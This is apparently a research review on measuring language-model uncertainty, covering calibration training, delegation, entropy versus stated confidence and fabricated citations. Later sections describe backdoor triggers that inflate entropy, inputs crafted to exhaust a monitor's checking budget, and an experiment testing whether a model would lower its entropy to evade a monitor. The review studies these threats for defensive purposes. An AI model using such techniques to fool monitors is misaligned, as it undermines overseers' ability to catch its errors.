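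In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They penalise a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B trained this way on maths had a calibration error of 0.17 on other kinds of question, compared with 0.22 when trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.48 with RLVR. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was about 3 points less accurate on maths with this method than with RLVR, and about 7 points less accurate with Damani and colleagues' reward.

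With Lee and Lee's extra penalties, a model no longer scores highest by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model scores highest by stating 40%. This understatement may help on unfamiliar questions by offsetting overconfidence, but a user who applies a 75% threshold would reject some answers that are at least 75% likely to be right.

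### Passing the question on

Declining to answer is less of a loss if a stronger model can take over. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. They first sample five answers to each problem to see whether the model can solve it, then use reinforcement learning to reward choices that match what the samples showed.

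On maths problems, the trained Qwen3-4B chose between solving and delegating with a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for agreement between five answers. Macro F1 weights the two choices equally and has a maximum of 1. Choosing took about 151 tokens per problem and didn't require a full solution.

Training a model to delegate can also damage its ability to solve problems. When the researchers fine-tuned models directly on the correct choices, the models kept an average of only 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science. Reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of it.

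The definition of a solvable maths problem is lenient, since one right answer in five attempts is enough. A problem that the model solves in 20% of attempts would count as solvable 67% of the time, although the threshold for c = 3 is 75%. Anyone using the method where errors are serious would need stricter labels.

### New kinds of question and errors that pass

A threshold fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. The separate confidence classifier in Damani and colleagues' study had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other datasets. The version trained on maths had an error of 0.10 on maths and 0.33 on other datasets. A conformal guarantee also fails in this situation, because it assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

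In Liu's results, Qwen3-14B did worse on HotpotQA without the supporting paragraphs than on TruthfulQA, yet its average token entropy was lower (0.147 versus 0.188). A system using a single entropy threshold would therefore tend to answer more often on HotpotQA, where more of its answers are wrong. Even within TruthfulQA, higher entropy went with errors in 12 categories of question and with right answers in the other 12. In those other 12, a threshold chosen on the whole dataset would make the system decline the questions it was more likely to get right.

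A threshold can also become outdated. On FreshQA, which asks about changing facts, accuracy was 22.9% on questions from before the models' training cutoff and 2.0% on questions from after 2025. Entropy still ranked errors fairly well on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77, but when only 2% of answers are right, an entropy level that once corresponded to a 75% chance of being right almost certainly no longer does.

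Confident errors are harder to deal with because they occur even on familiar questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the 2025 preprint, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining when uncertain prevents only the errors that come with uncertainty. In Kalai and colleagues' test, 13% to 37% of the answers that passed the consistency check were wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats every time unless the system declines every question.

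A system that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, so an error rate means little without the share of questions answered and the number of correct answers lost. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were usually right to, which suggests that excessive caution wasn't the main problem in the models they tested. Stricter penalties for wrong answers could make models too cautious. A developer can check for both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions by labelling random samples of the answers the system gives and the questions it declines.

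## Can entropy be manipulated, and is it harder to fake than words?

People can change the entropy of a model's outputs by retraining the model, altering its input or changing the software around it. Entropy is harder to fake than a statement of confidence in one respect, because a model that samples from a narrow distribution must give less varied answers, though those answers can still be wrong.

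### The case for trusting entropy over words

Training can teach a model to write "I'm certain" about anything. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand argue that entropy deserves more trust than such statements because it comes from the same computation that picks the words. They argue that under standard training, a model can't adjust its entropy without also affecting how often it is right.

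Researchers put 200 questions to four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half the questions had known answers, including odd ones such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The other half had no answer, because they concerned invented people, events and citations, or things nobody could know. The models tended to state higher confidence when they were less accurate, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.36. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757, while no combination of text features, such as length and hedging phrases, exceeded 0.70.

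The AUROC of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones. Of the 800 responses, 75.8% were correct, so about 194 were wrong. But 400 responses were to unanswerable questions, so at least 206 of those must have been correct, for example because the model declined to answer. The 0.757 counts high entropy on these responses as a success too, so the AUROC for detecting errors could be higher or lower.

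### What can't a reader of the text know?

Mason and Anand also offer a proof that no observer who sees only text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists and an honest model reports its conclusion. In another it doesn't exist and an honest model declines. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, it gives each response with the same probability in both worlds. To be honest with probability at least 1 − ε in both, it would need

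(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ≤ 1

which is impossible if ε is below 0.5.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer entropy to text. If the model's probabilities are identical in both worlds, so is its entropy, and seeing the entropy wouldn't help an observer tell the worlds apart. The argument usually doesn't apply to real models because their training data differ between the two worlds. A model trained on the study behaves differently from one that wasn't, and the difference can appear in its text as well as its entropy.

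A second proof concerns training. If a claim takes too much work to check, a supervisor sees the same text whether the claim is true or invented and has to give it the same reward, so training on that claim can't teach the model when to decline. The argument is sound for a single claim, but a model may learn caution on questions the supervisor can check and apply it to others. Mason and Anand verified the proofs by computer, but they acknowledge that this shows only that the conclusions follow from their definitions, not that the definitions fit real models.

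The observer in these proofs also gets only one response and can't ask follow-up questions. Agrawal (2023) dropped that restriction in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* by asking models about references they had produced. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references and often named the correct authors for real ones, so the method exposed fabrications from text alone.

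### Where to spend a checking budget

In the practical part of their study, Mason and Anand ask which answers should get an expensive check, such as a human review, when a system can check only some. The table gives accuracy after the check has replaced the fabrications it found with refusals. The random row is a calculation that assumes every check corrects any error.

| How the system chooses answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
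| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By response length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a database lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Out of 1,000 answers, 242 would be wrong without any checks. Choosing 300 answers to check by entropy would catch 144 of those errors, compared with 118 by length and 73 at random. Entropy is useful for deciding which answers to check, but 98 errors would remain. Computing it added about 2.4% overhead to generating answers, while using length adds none. These gains come from a test in which half the questions had no answer, and Mason and Anand warn that thresholds chosen on it won't transfer directly to other uses.

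They also expect entropy to become less informative as models become more honest, since a trained "I don't know" has entropy as low as a well-known fact. This matters more to a developer looking for needless refusals than for a monitor meant only to catch fabrications, because neither response is a fabrication.

### Is stated confidence really back to front?

In studies that used ordinary questions, stated confidence ranked answers better than chance, though usually worse than token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two measures on identical answers to four sets of questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used the model's confidence at the first token of the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested larger models on multiple-choice questions.

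| Study | Models | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token-based measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mason and Anand | Four small models | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Kim and Kang | Five small models | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| *The First Token Knows* | Three small models | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Kumaran | Four larger models | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.80 |

The reversal that Mason and Anand found may come from their questions, many of which they designed to provoke fabrication. If they scored stated confidence by whether the question was answerable, as they did for entropy, a model's correct certainty that a treaty never existed would also have counted against stated confidence as a measure. An AUROC of 0.28 is still informative, because an observer who knew about the reversal could flip the scores and get 0.72. This is another reason to doubt that text reveals nothing.

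The result in Kim and Kang's study depended on which prompt they used to measure token probability. Token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did when they measured it in the prompt that had produced the answers. Its lead was smaller in a prompt that asked only for a short answer. When they measured the same answers after a bare question, its AUROC was only 0.57, well below that of stated confidence. A monitor should therefore record probabilities while the model writes, instead of scoring the text afterwards in a different prompt.

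Newer models seem to report their confidence more usefully. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 across four models on one group of tasks and from 0.62 to 0.75 on two others. On the first group, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement between ten samples, a measure related to semantic entropy, for three of the four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence scored 0.85 and agreement scored 0.75.

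Stated confidence is still too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six companies' leading models and found that the models had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of them. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5 across 123 answers, while 83% of those answers were right.

Kumaran's explanation for the weaker ranking is that a model reporting 95% confidence is mostly expressing its readiness to stand by the answer. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 when models chose from labelled categories. The difference for token probability was only 0.02. After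 Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, the remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness.

### Invented citations

Mason and Anand write in one place that fabrications often have low entropy, and in another that plausible fabrications have high entropy. Two figure captions contradict each other in the same way. Part of the confusion comes from the word "confidence". Their main finding, that models are most confident when fabricating, is about the confidence stated in the output text. That can be 95% even for a name picked from a dozen candidates, so high stated confidence and high entropy can occur together.

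The direct claim that fabrications have low entropy can't be the general rule. Mason and Anand describe citations as the case in which entropy "inverts", which makes sense only if fabrications normally have high entropy. Villani and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that more next tokens are plausible when the training data offer weaker support for an answer. The caption that gives fabrications lower entropy is probably a mistake.

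Mason and Anand suggest that a model can fluently produce a citation in a plausible format, while recalling real bibliographic details introduces uncertainty. Their evidence is thin, because their 200 questions include 25 about fabricated citations, but the categories they list have no matching set about real ones.

Even when its average entropy is low, a model may rarely invent the same citation twice. Suppose a reference has 40 tokens, of which 36 are fully predictable and the other four are each an even choice among seven options. The average entropy is 0.19 nats per token, but the model could produce 2,401 different references, so two samples would rarely match.

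*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found this kind of variation in ten models that answered each request three times. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those in two or more. The strict matching rule counted many slightly garbled real references as invented. Loosening it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's measured rate of invented references from 56.8% to 22.8%, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the two groups. Repeated sampling can therefore catch invented citations that average token entropy misses.

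Repetition is weaker evidence that a citation is correct when a model tends to return to the same wrong source. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), models answering questions about Saudi data protection law wrongly cited Article 13 of that law twelve times. Their stated confidence in fabricated citations averaged 0.91, so it didn't help identify them. Judging a citation without looking it up is also unreliable. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged whether 100 citations, half of them valid, were real, and averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing.

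Models still often fabricate references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply. Even when models named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only about half the time. Agrawal's follow-up questions might therefore cast doubt on many real papers. A database lookup avoids both problems.

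### Attacks on uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, showed that training can change a model's entropy without changing its answer. They trained four open models to respond to a hidden trigger. When the trigger appeared in a multiple-choice question, the model spread its probability across the options, but the same option remained the most likely. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 97% to 100% of test questions, although any rise, however small, counted as a success. The effect carried over to medical questions in three of the four models, but much less in the fourth.

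Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the trigger changes them to 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. The entropy rises from 0.17 to 1.38 nats, almost the maximum. A system that always takes the top option gives the same answer as before. But a system that samples at temperature 1 now gives that answer only 28% of the time, so the false uncertainty worsens its performance, and anyone who repeats the question will notice.

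Measuring entropy does not protect against false certainty, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer really does have low entropy. Mason and Anand argue that standard training prevents a model from being highly confident in wrong tokens, but ordinary models make consistent errors, which contradicts this, and rewarding certainty can make such errors more common. They leave open whether adversarial training could break the link between entropy and correctness.

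Some tampering lowers entropy in a way that a monitor can detect. *ConfGuard* (2025) reports that when a hidden trigger makes a model produce a particular text, the model assigns abnormally high and steady probabilities to the tokens of that text, which a monitor can detect as the model writes. A trigger that raises uncertainty, like Zeng and colleagues', would not leave this sign.

Attackers can also raise entropy through the input alone. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) crafted inputs that raised token entropy and made reasoning models repeatedly express self-doubt, which made answers up to 31.5 times longer. They aimed to increase computing costs, but raised entropy could also disrupt a monitor. If a system checks the most uncertain 10% of its answers, an attacker could take up every check by making such inputs a tenth of the traffic.

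Simpler changes to the prompt can also make uncertainty measures less reliable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 of these measures on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Typos and earlier conversation did little harm to most of them. Adding an instruction to sound confident did more harm, especially to measures based on token probabilities in GPT-4o mini. Measures based on agreement between samples were less affected.

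Attackers can manipulate stated confidence as well. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% with small changes to prompts, which often changed the answers too. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse. The two studies used different attacks and measures, so their results can't be used to determine which signal is more robust.

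### Changes that need no attacker

A developer can change the entropy of a model's outputs without changing the model or its underlying uncertainty, for example by lowering the temperature. Many systems also truncate the token distribution, either by keeping a fixed number of the likeliest tokens (top-k) or by keeping the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold (top-p). With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, keeping the top two tokens and rescaling reduces the entropy from 0.39 to 0.21 nats, and a top-p threshold of 0.9 reduces it to zero.

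Output filters have a similar effect on measures that rely on repeated samples. If a model gives ten answers with ten different meanings, their discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 nats. If a filter replaces all ten with the same refusal, the entropy of what the user sees is zero. Someone outside the company can't tell whether the uniformity comes from the model or the filter.

### Who can see the probabilities?

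Outside observers can't use entropy if they have no access to it. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an API error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when asked for output in a fixed structure. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction goes back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

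Entropy can still be useful when only some token probabilities are available. Mason and Anand tested five more models through an API that returned only the five most likely tokens at each step, and entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88. But in a reasoning model, probabilities for the final answer alone would often be misleading. If the reasoning has already concluded that the answer is Sydney, the final answer "Sydney" has almost no entropy, even if the choice was uncertain earlier.

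Without token probabilities, outsiders can still sample a model repeatedly and compare the meanings of its answers, but they may not be able to control the sampling settings. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores settings for temperature, top-p and top-k. An outsider can measure how much the deployed system's answers vary, but can't set the temperature to 1 as Farquhar and colleagues did.

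Mason and Anand conclude that when a company exports only text, it alone can verify its model's honesty. Exporting probabilities doesn't remove the need for trust, because outsiders receive only the numbers the company chooses to send. They can partly check those numbers by sampling from the model. If the company reports a probability of 0.9 for a first token at temperature 1, about 90% of samples should begin with that token. This check can reveal false numbers, but it can't reveal that a model is confidently wrong.

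### Could a model shape its own entropy?

None of these studies tested whether a model would change its entropy on its own initiative to mislead a monitor. Zeng and colleagues' models changed theirs because an attacker had trained them to, and training on certainty rewards lowers entropy even when the model has no information about a monitor.

Bakman and colleagues' instruction to be confident comes closer to manipulation, because it changed how well token probabilities tracked errors without any retraining. The result shows that context can weaken this error signal, but the model was following a request and had no monitor to evade.

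A model could lower its average entropy by repeating itself or leaving out its doubts, as models trained on certainty rewards do. To test directly whether a model would do this to evade a monitor, researchers could tell it that the monitor flags high entropy, give it a reason to avoid being flagged, and compare its answers with those it gives when it knows of no monitor. If entropy fell on wrong answers while accuracy stayed the same, the model would have made the monitor less useful. To show that this was intentional, researchers would also have to rule out the simpler possibility that mentioning a monitor makes any model write more predictably.
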